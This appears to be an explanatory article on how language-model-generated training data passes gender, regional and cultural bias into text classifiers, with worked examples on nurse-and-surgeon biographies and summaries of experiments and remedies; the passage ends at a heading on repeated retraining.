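# Bias from language models in synthetic training data for classifiers, and whether to release the data

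## How language models are used to write training data for classifiers

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters are a familiar example. Other classifiers sort customers' questions by what the customer wants, reviews by whether they are favourable, or news stories by topic. Developers usually train a classifier on texts whose categories, or labels, they already know, rather than writing the sorting rules by hand. A learning procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model (its weights) until the model's outputs match the labels as often as possible. Developers then test the classifier on labelled texts kept out of training. Its accuracy is the share of these texts that it puts in the right category.

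A recruiting site might use a classifier to predict, from the short biographies people post online, whether each person is a nurse or a surgeon. To train the classifier, the developer needs many biographies of both nurses and surgeons, each labeled with the correct profession.

Those labelled examples are usually the expensive part. Halterman (2023) explains in *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis* that political scientists have to define the category, write a codebook, train and pay annotators, and check their work. Rare categories require more reading. For example, if 0.5% of news stories describe police violence, annotators must read about 20,000 randomly chosen stories to find 100 that do. Copyright and privacy may then prevent the researcher from sharing the labelled data. Anaby-Tavor, Carmeli and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do Not Have Enough Data?* that a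 company building a chatbot may start with two, three or five examples of each kind of request, or with none. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, describe the same shortage in medicine, where conversations among patients, paramedics and nurses are private and costly to anonymise, and few involve rare diseases.

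Developers can get around this by using a pre-trained language model. The model has learned from a very large body of text to estimate how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next, given the tokens so far. Software produces text by drawing a token according to these probabilities, appending it, and repeating. Each draw depends on the text before it, so a developer can steer the output by choosing the opening words. For example, a developer can request a surgeon's biography and label the resulting text "surgeon". A language model used this way is called the generator, and its labeled texts form a synthetic dataset.

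The language model could classify the biographies itself, but a trained classifier can be far smaller, which makes it cheaper to run, and it can also be more accurate. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) had one large model write examples for four tasks in 11 languages and trained smaller models on them. With as few as 50 examples, the smaller models were more accurate than the large model, and with the full set they led by about 10 percentage points on average. The gain was largest in languages with little text online. In sentiment classification, which language models already do well, the cheapest method of training a small model never made it more accurate than the large one.

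### From GPT-2 to prompted chat models

Earlier methods of enlarging a small dataset altered existing sentences, by swapping in synonyms or translating a sentence into another language and back. Around 2020 researchers began to generate new sentences. Anaby-Tavor and colleagues took GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued its training on the few labelled sentences they had. Kumar, Choudhary and Cho (2020), in *Data Augmentation Using Pre-trained Transformer Models*, found that putting the category's name before each training text was enough to steer GPT-2 and two other models. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Training Data with Language Models*, prompted the generator without fine-tuning it or giving it human-labelled examples. Researchers later turned to chat models, and Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic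 Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for 3,000 texts per label in ten tasks.

Biomedical research also moved to newer models. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 59 studies from 2020 to April 2025. The early studies often used GPT-2, and the later ones often used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Of the 59 studies, 44 relied on prompting.

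Language models are now commonly used to write training data for classifiers, though nobody seems to have counted exactly how often. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, ran a keyword search over some 18,000 papers accepted at three leading conferences (ICML, NeurIPS and ACL) in 2024 and 2025, and concluded that synthetic data had become a routine part of machine-learning research. Their keywords cover synthetic data of every kind, so the share used for text classifiers remains unknown. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) lists supplementing scarce labelled data as a primary use of generated text. Users outside computer science include the World Bank, which describes using generated passages to help train a model that identifies mentions of datasets in research papers. *AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature*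 (2026) describes a method for building such a model, in which hand-labelled passages serve as seeds and each prompt specifies the type of mention and the subject area.

### The steps

The developer first chooses a language model to generate the examples. Pecher and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, because other researchers could repeat the work and because it wrote the best examples in their preliminary tests. The choice affects more than fluency, since every example draws on the text the model was trained on. Halterman notes that prompting fails when that text includes too little on the subject, as GPT-2's did for legal statutes.

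Researchers then choose between prompting and fine-tuning the generator. Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights and requires a collection of texts in the right style. Halterman fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 20,000 tweets about the war in Ukraine, which began after GPT-2's training data ended. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. To generate film reviews, Meng and colleagues began the text with "Rating: 5.0" for a favourable review and "Rating: 1.0" for an unfavourable one. Chat models accept fuller instructions. Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5-Turbo to imagine itself a reviewer on a film website, asked for a review with a given verdict and length, and then repeatedly asked for something more diverse. Adding a few real examples to the prompt raised the accuracy of the resulting classifiers by almost 9 percentage points on average.

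Sampling settings also affect the generated text. A low "temperature" raises the chance that the model picks the most likely next token, which makes the text plain and repetitive. Raising the temperature adds variety but eventually produces nonsense. Halterman tried 56 combinations of such settings on the Ukraine tweets. A simple classifier could tell generated tweets from real ones 98% of the time with the worst settings and 64% of the time with the best.

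Every text also needs a label. In class-conditional generation the developer asks for a text of a given category and keeps that category as the label. The alternative is to generate text without regard to category and let another model assign the label afterwards, which makes it a pseudo-label. He, Nassar and colleagues (2021), in *Generate, Annotate, and Learn*, argue for pseudo-labels, and their argument is worth following because it identifies what a classifier learns from class-conditional text. Let P(y) be the frequency with which the developer requests category y, and g(x | y) the probability that the generator then writes text x. The classifier that best fits such data is

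f(y | x) = g(x | y) P(y) / Σ g(x | y′) P(y′),

where the sum runs over all categories y′. This is Bayes' rule applied to the generator. If the generator writes about surgeons in one way and nurses in another, that difference, whatever it consists of, is exactly what the classifier's training rewards it for picking up.

He and colleagues also tested this on a standard sentiment benchmark, where a classifier trained on human-written data scored 94.8. Adding GPT-2's texts with the labels originally requested lowered the score to 92.9, while adding class-conditional texts with pseudo-labels from a classifier raised it to 95.4. GPT-2 often drifted from the requested category. Later generators do so less, and the class-conditional datasets of Pecher and colleagues worked well. The drop in accuracy therefore looks more like a weakness of GPT-2 than a general rule, though the formula holds for any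 generator.

A developer can also have people label the generated texts, but this brings back the cost that generation was meant to save. Halterman found hand-labelling unnecessary for one task, detecting news of assaults. A classifier trained on 35,000 generated stories with labels taken straight from the prompts did at least as well as one trained on the hand-labelled generated stories.

Developers commonly discard some of the generated texts before training. Meng and colleagues, for instance, generated about ten times as many texts as they kept. Developers then usually fine-tune a small pre-trained model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, on the synthetic dataset, alone or mixed with human-written text. The synthetic share, written γ, is the fraction of the training set that came from the generator. When γ = 1, the training set contains no human-written examples.

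How much accuracy a classifier loses when it is trained on generated text instead of real data depends on the task. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a BERT classifier for news topics reached 95.3% with real data and 89.3% with text generated from instructions alone. For recognising humour, the figures were 97.0% and 61.7%. Telling nurses from surgeons is presumably more like sorting news than recognising humour, so a developer could well see a respectable overall accuracy and not investigate further.

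Once the classifier works, the developer can delete the synthetic dataset, withhold it (keep it without publishing), or publish it, either openly or by gated release, where people apply for access and state their purpose. Deleting the dataset at this stage does not change the classifier's weights, whereas rejecting a sample before training prevents the classifier from learning from it.

### What there is to release

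Someone could publish three parts of this pipeline: the generator, the synthetic dataset and the classifier's weights. The generator is generally another organisation's product, already public or available only through a paid service, so the developer has a new model to release only after fine-tuning it. Anyone who has the synthetic dataset can read the text, count how often women appear among the surgeons, or train a different classifier on it. Anyone who has the classifier's weights can run it on any biography and see its prediction, but cannot read the examples it was trained on.

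Prompts and code are a fourth item. Halterman recommends publishing prompts so that readers can judge whether the description in them matches the concept under study; one of Halterman's own prompts defines populism. Prompts and code do not fully replace the dataset, because sampling is random and companies alter and retire their models, so the same prompt may produce a rather different set of biographies next year. Rao and colleagues counted 30 of their 59 studies as giving access to data, a figure that appears to include data available only on request.

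### Two kinds of bias, and label error

Halterman warns that language models learn the biases in their training text, and says researchers should check whether a classifier trained on generated text relies on group stereotypes. A model trained on generated text can pick up the generator's bias, sometimes in a stronger form, which is called bias inheritance. The bias can take two forms, which need different checks.

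Representation bias means that some groups, places or ways of writing appear too rarely or too often. For example, almost every surgeon in a set of generated biographies might have trained in the United States. Association bias means that a group is tied to a category or trait more strongly than in the reference set, the human-written data used for comparison. For example, nearly all the generated nurses might be women, a larger share than in real biographies. Either bias can occur without the other. A dataset of 500 female nurses and 500 male surgeons has equal numbers of women and men, but gender and profession are perfectly associated.

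Label error is a different fault from bias, and a careful reader can find it by looking at a single text. For example, if the developer requests a surgeon's biography and the generator describes a nurse who assists in the operating theatre, the text carries the wrong label. Bias seldom shows up in a single text, because each of the 500 biographies of female nurses may be believable and correctly labelled. It appears only when somebody counts the nurses by gender. The two faults can overlap if the generator describes a nurse instead of a surgeon mainly when the subject is a woman, since the wrong labels then fall mostly on women's biographies.

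### The Bias in Bios corpus

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) provides real data for a classifier like the nurse-and-surgeon one. The corpus contains 397,340 English biographies covering 28 occupations, and several experiments on inherited bias use it. The researchers searched 16 crawls from 2014 to 2018 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. Professors are the largest group, with 118,400 biographies, and rappers the smallest, with 1,406. The median biography is 72 tokens long. The researchers took the label from the sentence that names the occupation and removed that sentence from the text, so a classifier has to predict "nurse" from what remains, such as a degree and years of experience in patient support. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, which, as they acknowledge,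 limits the corpus to two genders.

The main measure is the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between groups in how often the classifier recognises true members of a category. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A simple classifier, trained on the human-written biographies with names and pronouns left in, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women therefore made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised. Across occupations, the gap tended to disadvantage whichever gender was in the minority.

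Removing first names and pronouns narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but did not close them. Even then, a separate classifier predicted a person's gender correctly up to 68% of the time in a sample where chance accuracy was 50%. This was partly because of words such as "husband" and "women", and the researchers judged it unfeasible to delete every word that correlates with gender.

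Since none of this involved a generator, a classifier trained on generated biographies may show a gender gap that it would also have shown if trained on human-written ones. To attribute the gap to the generator, an experimenter needs to compare the classifier with the same one trained on human text. The corpus also represents the professions imperfectly because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note, people with biographies online differ from the workforce as a whole.

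## How a generator's bias reaches the classifier

Suppose the recruiting site's developer uses class-conditional generation to get 1,000 biographies of nurses and 1,000 of surgeons. Even if every label is correct, the classifier can misrepresent who works as a nurse, because it learns the frequencies in the dataset, which come from the generator.

### What the best-fitting classifier learns

He and colleagues state the formula for the best-fitting classifier without deriving it, but the derivation is short. As before, P(y) is the share of requests for category y, here one half for each profession, and g(x | y) is the probability that the generator answers such a request with text x. Text x with label y therefore appears in the dataset with frequency g(x | y) P(y). The classifier assigns probability f(y | x) to category y given text x.

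Training usually minimises cross-entropy. The penalty on each example is −log f(y | x), where y is the label. It is zero if the classifier gave the label a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Over a large synthetic dataset the average penalty is

R(f) = −Σₓ Σ_y g(x | y) P(y) log f(y | x).

A flexible enough classifier can have different probabilities for every text, so the sum splits into a separate small problem for each text. For a given x, write w_y for g(x | y) P(y). The problem is to make −Σ w_y log f(y | x) as small as possible while the probabilities add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a sliver of probability from one category to another must leave the penalty unchanged, and this happens only if w_y / f(y | x) is the same for every category. The probabilities are then proportional to the w_y. Dividing by their total gives

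f*(y | x) = g(x | y) P(y) / Σ g(x | y′) P(y′),

where the asterisk marks the best-fitting classifier.

A classifier trained on human-written data follows the same formula, with the real frequency of text x among members of category y in place of g(x | y). So if each category makes up the same share of both datasets, the two classifiers differ in this idealised setting only where the generator's text frequencies differ from the real ones.

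With two categories it is easier to work with odds:

odds of surgeon = [P(surgeon) / P(nurse)] × [g(x | surgeon) / g(x | nurse)].

The developer chooses how many biographies to request for each occupation, and the generator determines what those biographies say. Requesting more biographies of surgeons multiplies the odds of the label "surgeon" by the same amount for every biography, whether it describes a man or a woman, so it cannot undo a skew that affects only women.

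A real classifier only approximates f*, because it trains on a limited number of examples and starts from pre-trained weights that carry their own associations. The formula gives the direction in which training moves the classifier and where it would end up with unlimited data.

### A prediction that flips

Suppose that 80% of real nurses and 30% of real surgeons are women, but in the generated biographies the figures are 98% and 10%. Each dataset has as many nurses as surgeons. Suppose also that within each occupation, a person's gender is unrelated to the rest of the biography, and that the rest is distributed the same way in the real and generated data. The probability of a text given the occupation is then the probability of the gender times the probability of everything else.

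Suppose the details in a woman's biography other than her gender, such as a fellowship and a list of procedures, are together four times as common among surgeons as among nurses. On that evidence alone, the odds that she is a surgeon rather than a nurse would be 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

A classifier fitted to the real data also uses her gender. Women are 30% of surgeons and 80% of nurses, so the odds become 4 × 0.30/0.80 = 1.5, and the probability of "surgeon" is 1.5/2.5 = 0.60. The classifier gets her profession right, but with less confidence than without the gender cue. With generated data, the odds are 4 × 0.10/0.98 ≈ 0.41 and the probability is 0.29, so the classifier mislabels her as a nurse.

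With the real data, the classifier labels a woman a surgeon only if the rest of her biography favours surgeon by more than 0.80/0.30, or about 2.7 to 1. With the generated data, the threshold is 9.8 to 1, so the classifier also misses the female surgeons whose biographies fall between those two figures. Their number depends on how informative the biographies are, which is one reason a given skew in the dataset does not cause a fixed drop in the classifier's performance. The threshold for labelling a man a nurse also rises, from 3.5 to 1 with real data to 45 to 1 with generated data.

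### How much generated text it takes

In a mixed training set with synthetic share γ, the proportion of women among the nurses is 0.80(1 − γ) + 0.98γ, and among the surgeons it is 0.30(1 − γ) + 0.10γ. The prediction flips when the odds reach 1:

4 × (0.30 − 0.20γ) = 0.80 + 0.18γ,

which gives γ = 0.40/0.98, or about 41%.

| Synthetic share | Women among nurses | Women among surgeons | Probability of "surgeon" |
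|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 30% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 84% | 26% | 0.55 |
| 41% | 87% | 22% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 89% | 20% | 0.47 |
| 100% | 98% | 10% | 0.29 |

A developer with 1,000 human-written biographies would pass the threshold after adding about 700 generated ones. That is a small number for someone using a generator to produce text cheaply.

The 41% figure applies only to this biography and these proportions, so it isn't a safe limit for other data. If the other evidence favours surgeon only 3 to 1, the prediction flips at 13%. At 6 to 1 it flips at 72%, and at 10 to 1 it never flips. As γ rises, the first women the classifier misjudges are therefore those whose biographies give the weakest evidence of their occupation. Overall accuracy may hardly change even as these errors increase.

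### The skew may not be the expected one

The generated proportions in the example follow the stereotype for both professions, but those from actual generators don't always. In *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories*, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) prompted four models from 2023 for 500 short stories each about nurses, surgeons and doctors. Nurses were "she" in 98% of GPT-4's stories and in 100% of those by GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini-pro and Llama-2-70b-chat, while 88% of nurses in the US Census are women. Surgeons were "she" in 36% to 80% of the stories, depending on the model, compared with 18% women among surgeons in the Census.

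If GPT-4's proportions (98% and 80%) replace the invented ones in the formula, the probability of "surgeon" for the woman in the example rises to 0.77, but a male nurse can now be misclassified. If his biography, gender aside, favours nurse 4 to 1, the classifier gives "nurse" a probability of 0.53 with the example's real data and 0.29 with GPT-4's proportions, so his prediction flips instead of hers. A developer who checked only whether the classifier recognised female surgeons would miss this error.

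Small changes to the prompt shifted these proportions substantially. When Menz and colleagues described the surgeon as "arrogant", "impolite" or "unempathetic", every model used "she" for fewer than 12% of the surgeons. At least 92% of the nurses were still "she", whatever the adjective. These figures are close to the invented ones in the worked example, so a developer who adds personality words to make the biographies more varied could accidentally produce a similar skew.

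The gender skew in generated biographies is similarly hard to predict. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for biographies without mentioning gender. The model wrote more women than men for every profession they studied except architect, including professor and software engineer. They suspect that imbalances in Llama's training data caused this. Menz and colleagues suggest that newer models' curated training data and the developers' fine-tuning may explain the large number of women in their stories. Neither group tested its explanation, but whatever the cause, the stereotype is a poor guide to the direction of the skew for someone building a dataset.

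### Groups the generator leaves out

Generators can also fail to write about a group at all, and the formula then behaves differently depending on where the group is missing.

If the generator writes about a group in one category but never in another, g(x | y) is zero for texts about that group in the second category, and so is f*. Three of the four models in the stories above wrote practically no male nurses. A classifier fitted perfectly to data with no male nurses would give every man a zero probability of being a nurse, even if his biography described years of work on hospital wards. Real classifiers are less extreme because they train on finite data and start from pre-trained weights, but the data contain no examples that would correct the bias.

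If the group is missing from every category, the numerator and the denominator are both zero and the formula has no value. For example, if the generator never writes in a certain dialect, training doesn't penalize the classifier's mistakes on texts in that dialect. Its behaviour there depends on its pre-trained weights and on whichever generated texts happen to be similar. It may do well or badly, and you can't find out which from the synthetic dataset or from a test set made by the same generator.

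Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, measured how much regional bias a plain class-conditional prompt can produce. They asked ChatGPT for *New York Times* stories on 26 topics, naming only the topic, and trained a separate classifier to identify the region each story was about. It placed 68% of the stories in North America and 0.69% in Africa. The real articles also lean heavily towards North America, so much of this skew reflects the real data. Among tennis stories, though, far more of the real articles were about North America than Oceania, while the reverse was true of the generated ones.

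The generated stories also had a vocabulary of only 20,600 words, compared with about 70,800 in an equally large set of real articles. Variety seems to affect the classifier's performance more than stray wrong labels do. Yu and colleagues gained less than 2 percentage points on two datasets from techniques for handling mislabelled examples, but more than 5 from prompts that also specified a subtopic, length, style and location (or their equivalents). Li, Zhu and colleagues also found that generated texts were generally less varied than real ones, with the largest gap in subjective tasks such as recognising humour or sarcasm.

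Real examples in the prompt increased the variety, but they can also introduce bias. If a developer pastes in three biographies of female nurses, the generator may continue that pattern. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) studies this effect in tabular data by varying the skew in the prompt's examples and measuring how far the generated rows shift.

### Sampling settings that favour typical text

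Even a generator that had learned the real proportions exactly could produce a skewed dataset, because most sampling settings make likely tokens even more likely. Temperature is the simplest example. At temperature t, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose a biography's gender depends on a single choice between "she" and "he", and the generator's probabilities match the real proportions, with 80% "she" for nurses and 30% for surgeons. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of women among nurses to 0.80² / (0.80² + 0.20²) = 94% and lowers it among surgeons to 16%. The woman whose biography favours surgeon 4 to 1 now gets a 0.40 probability of being a surgeon, so her prediction flips even though the generator's probabilities were accurate.

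Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability passes p. With p = 0.75 in the same example, top-p sampling keeps only "she" for nurses, so it generates no male nurses. For surgeons, "he" reaches only 70%, so both pronouns stay and their proportions don't change. The same setting can therefore remove a minority from one category but not from another. Real biographies reveal gender through many words, including names, so the effect will seldom be this clear-cut.

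In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, continue the opening words of real biographies from the Bias in Bios corpus at several temperatures. At low temperatures, the generated text had a much less varied vocabulary than the human-written biographies. At 0.9, its vocabulary was nearly as varied as theirs. At 1.2, it was more varied, but the content drifted away from the originals.

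Sampling settings also affect how a generator portrays people. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, openings such as "The Muslim man was regarded as" and counted how often the continuation portrayed the group negatively. Across the values of k they tried, the share of texts about Christians that were negative ranged from 17.4% to 36.3%. In one comparison between Christians and Muslims, the group that GPT-2 portrayed more favourably changed at p ≈ 0.65. Differences between groups shrank as the settings became more permissive, which fits the arithmetic above, but they shrank because negative portrayals of the better-treated groups increased faster. As GPT-2's temperature rose, negative portrayals of women went from 15.6% to 28.1%, and of men from 26.6% to 32.9%.

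Some evidence suggests that the most conservative decoding methods are not always the most biased. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) ranks beam search, which looks for a highly probable whole sequence, as the least varied of four methods but also as relatively low in bias on several scores. Most of those scores compare the sentiment of texts about different groups, so a method could do well on them and still make every nurse a woman.

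Raising the temperature restores variety only if the variety is still present in the generator's probabilities. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that traces the loss of variety to preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. After this stage, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in one test set, all the answers to the same question had the same meaning. The cited work attributes this to the learned probabilities, not the sampling, which would explain why Yu and colleagues found that a higher temperature did little for their classifiers. Not every model loses variety, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also deals with models whose output is too varied.

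### Labels that come from another model

With pseudo-labels, a labelling model chooses the labels instead of the generator, so the labels include that model's mistakes. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) illustrate the danger in *Data Feedback Loops* with pictures of female health workers who could be either doctors or nurses. Suppose there are twice as many nurses as doctors and nothing in the pictures tells them apart. Labelling them all "nurse" would be most accurate, but a model trained on those labels would learn that no woman in such a picture is a doctor. Assigning labels at random, two-thirds "nurse" and one-third "doctor", would produce more errors but preserve the proportions.

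The same thing happens to biographies. In the example's real data, a woman whose biography favours surgeon over nurse by only 2 to 1, leaving her gender aside, has a 0.43 probability of being a surgeon. A labeller that always picks the more likely category labels 100 such women as nurses, although 43 of them are surgeons. Soft pseudo-labels avoid this by keeping the probabilities, so the new classifier's training target is "0.43 surgeon, 0.57 nurse".

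Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on how much bias can grow when a model is repeatedly retrained on labels from its predecessor. If each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, and a single round of training can shift the measured bias by at most δ, the total shift is at most δ(m + k)/m. This limit is 2δ when m and k are equal, and 10δ when there are nine model-labelled examples for each human-labelled one. The proof assumes that the inputs come from the same real source in every round and that only the labels are artificial. That assumption fails for synthetic datasets in which the generator writes the inputs too.

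### What relabelling repaired in GAL

The "generate, annotate, and learn" (GAL) method of He et al. uses soft pseudo-labels. It dates from the GPT-2 period, but its ablation, an experiment that changes one component at a time, is still a useful test of what new labels can do. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a task's texts without the labels and had it generate up to 40 times as many texts as the original dataset. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the human-labelled data then gave each generated text a soft label. They trained a fresh RoBERTa on both sets, repeating the human-written examples so that the two sets had equal weight, and used this new model as the labeller for the next round. The average score over eight language tasks rose from 86.2 to 87.2 after one round and levelled off at 87.4.

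For the ablation, they fine-tuned GPT-2 to write texts for a requested category. Using the requested categories as labels lowered the classifier's score on SST-2, a sentiment benchmark, while relabelling the texts raised it above its starting point. The swing was larger on CoLA, where the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The score there fell from 63.6 to 58.4 with the requested labels and rose to 65.2 with the new ones.

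GPT-2 did not always write an example that fit the requested label. In a small check, He and colleagues had a person label 100 examples it had generated for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The requested label was right for 72 of them, and the label RoBERTa assigned was right for 90.

A good labeller can correct wrong labels one text at a time, but relabelling can't correct a skew in the texts themselves. In the 2,000 biographies from the start of this section, 980 of the nurses and 100 of the surgeons are women. If each biography plainly describes the profession requested, a perfect labeller would leave every label unchanged. The dataset would still have only 20 male nurses where the real proportions would give 200, and 100 female surgeons instead of 300. A classifier that uses gender to predict profession makes few mistakes on such a dataset, so training does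 little to discourage it.

Soft labels help with the ambiguous biographies. With enough data, a classifier trained on them learns to reproduce its labeller's probabilities, regardless of what the generator was prompted to write. A labeller fitted to the real data would give the woman in the worked example a 0.60 probability of being a surgeon, and a classifier that copied it perfectly would also give her 0.60, not 0.29. But the classifier can copy the labeller well only where it has enough generated texts to learn from, and biographies like hers are rare in the generated set. He and colleagues note that their method depends on the labeller and on how closely the generated texts match real ones. The labeller also passes on its own associations (without the gender cue, her probability would be 0.80), and training it requires human-labelled biographies, which the developer may have used a generator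 to avoid collecting.

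## What experiments have found about inherited bias

The formula for the best-fitting classifier gives the direction in which generated data push a model, but only an experiment can show how far a real model moves after limited training. There are few such experiments, and their results differ. In two, researchers trained a language model on biographies it had written and found changes in how it treated men and women. Another found that generated sentence pairs hardly strengthened a known shortcut in a reading task. In a fourth, a language model marked schoolchildren's essays a little more harshly than people had, but by similar amounts for most groups. None of these experiments used the recruiting site's procedure, in which a chat model writes the biographies and a smaller, separate classifier learns from them.

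### One round of generated biographies

Li and colleagues ran the broadest experiment as part of their study of bias inheritance, in which they also counted more women than men in most of Llama's biographies. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of biographies it had generated and human-written ones from the Bias in Bios corpus. The training set had 3,600 biographies of architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers, of which 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50% were synthetic. The human-written biographies came from a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every profession. Li and colleagues then had the fine-tuned model name the profession in 1,800 real biographies, half of them women's. They also asked it to recommend a salary for real biographies, and to pick one person to hire from eight names described as having similar qualifications.

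Most of the generated text was deliberately biased, using prompts for six types of bias. Each prompt described one person or compared two, and it stated one characteristic, stated several, or implied them through a name such as João. The comparing prompts placed two people in the same workplace and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one", leaving the model to choose between the man and the woman. A seventh, neutral prompt read "Write a 100 words biography of a [profession]". This is roughly what a developer would type, so the neutral results are the ones relevant to ordinary generation.

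With every prompt and every synthetic share, accuracy rose on men's biographies and fell on women's. This narrowed the gap, because accuracy was higher for women from the start. In Li and colleagues' plots, it ranges from about 80% to 82% for men and from about 84.5% to 87% for women, although they describe the gap as widening at the expense of the minority. A developer who tracked only the gap would have counted the change as an improvement, despite the loss of accuracy for women. The figures are also averages over six professions, which might hardly change even if a classifier got worse at recognising both male nurses and female software engineers.

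The same kind of generated text that narrowed one gap between men and women widened the gap in recommended salaries. When Li and colleagues added generated biographies, recommended salaries rose for both men and women, but more for men, with every prompt except the one that compared two people by name. The recommended salaries ranged from about $115,000 to $135,000 for men and from about $100,000 to $115,000 for women.

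In the hiring task, the neutral prompt produced larger disparities than any of the deliberately biased prompts. After fine-tuning, Llama also chose Spanish names more often and Arabic names less often, although the neutral prompt mentions no culture. A developer who checked the generated biographies only for gender would have had no warning of this shift.

It is harder to tell whether these changes came from biased content or from machine-written text in general, because the experiment had no unbiased set of generated biographies for comparison. Generated biographies differ from real ones in other ways too. For instance, the prompts asked for 100 words, which is longer than most biographies in the corpus. All seven prompts moved accuracy in the same direction, which suggests something common to all the generated text was at least partly responsible. With the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more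 biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, yet became less accurate on real women's biographies. Extra examples of a group evidently don't help that group if they are unlike real ones. Li and colleagues suspect that Llama saw more text about men in its original training, but they did not test this.

### Different models, opposite directions

Li and colleagues repeated the salary and hiring tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 89,600 biographies, half of them generated, and the effect reversed. Recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women. Women's share of the hiring recommendations, already roughly three-quarters or more, also rose.

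They also tried four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. As with Llama, men's salaries rose more than women's and fewer women were hired. The salary gap was generally wider in the larger models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B showed the opposite pattern. It is an earlier Qwen model trained further on the output of DeepSeek-R1, so the later stages of training may matter more here than model size.

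Li and colleagues similarly suggest that developers tune models such as GPT-4o-mini to be fair, and that training on the models' own output strengthens the tendency. This may explain the hiring decisions, but it can't fully explain why so many of the people generators write about are women. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports that a base model, which had not yet been tuned this way, already gave women a higher share than US labour statistics do in nearly all of 84 occupations. A developer therefore can't infer the direction of the skew from the fact that a chat model has been tuned for fairness.

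### Abuse detection and cultural bias

Half of the study by Li and colleagues dealt with gender. To study cultural bias, they took questions and answers from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of international opinion surveys, and had Llama answer the questions as a person influenced by Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture. They fine-tuned Llama on a mixture of 2,833 human and generated answers, then tested how well it detected spam, offensive language, hate speech, misogyny, insults and similar content in 16,980 texts from 16 public datasets.

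When 10% or 20% of the training data was synthetic, performance generally improved on tasks that Li and colleagues classify as only indirectly related to bias, such as detecting spam and hate speech. It fell on those they classify as directly related, such as detecting misogyny and homophobia, and kept falling as the synthetic share grew. The changes were small, at most about four points on a measure that averages performance over the categories. The division between the tasks is also debatable, because detecting insults counts as directly related to bias but detecting hate speech against immigrants and women does not. Still, a single score for abuse detection could have risen while the model became worse at detecting misogyny.

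Li and colleagues offer three explanations, which they call conjectures. Llama's answers often differed from those of the people surveyed, more so for Arabic and Chinese culture than for Portuguese and Spanish. The generated biographies contained men and women in the wrong proportions. In plots of the model's internal representations, the generated texts usually lay apart from the human-written ones. Li and colleagues observed all three differences but did not remove one while keeping the others, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

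### Three remedies

For each explanation Li and colleagues tried a remedy during training. The simplest puts a warning in front of each generated text: "The following text may contain bias." Masking replaces names and other words that reveal a person's group with a placeholder, and turns "he" and "she" into "they". The most technical remedy adds a penalty to the training objective,

L = (average of φ over human-written examples − average of φ over generated examples)²,

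where φ is the list of numbers with which the model represents a text and its answer. The penalty pushes the model to represent both kinds of text alike.

All three remedies recovered some of the accuracy lost on women's biographies. The warning worked best overall and masking worst. Accuracy was higher for women than for men to begin with, so this gain does not necessarily make the results more equal. For salaries, the penalty worked best and narrowed the gap in nearly all cases, though at a synthetic share of 50% some prompts still left a wider gap than human-written data alone. Masking did better on the cultural tasks when the synthetic share was 5%. With GPT-4o-mini, masking raised men's salaries and their share of the hiring recommendations, but a gap remained. Li and colleagues conclude that no single remedy works in every case.

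Masking has the same weakness that De-Arteaga and colleagues found with names and pronouns, because other words also reveal gender. Less obviously, the penalty can miss a stronger link between gender and profession. In the earlier worked example, women were 55% of the real nurses and surgeons taken together and 54% of the generated ones, so the overall averages would barely differ, even though the generated data tie gender to profession far more tightly. The penalty can detect this only if φ represents the combination of gender and profession, not just each separately. A developer could avoid the problem by comparing averages within each profession.

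### Training on generated text again and again

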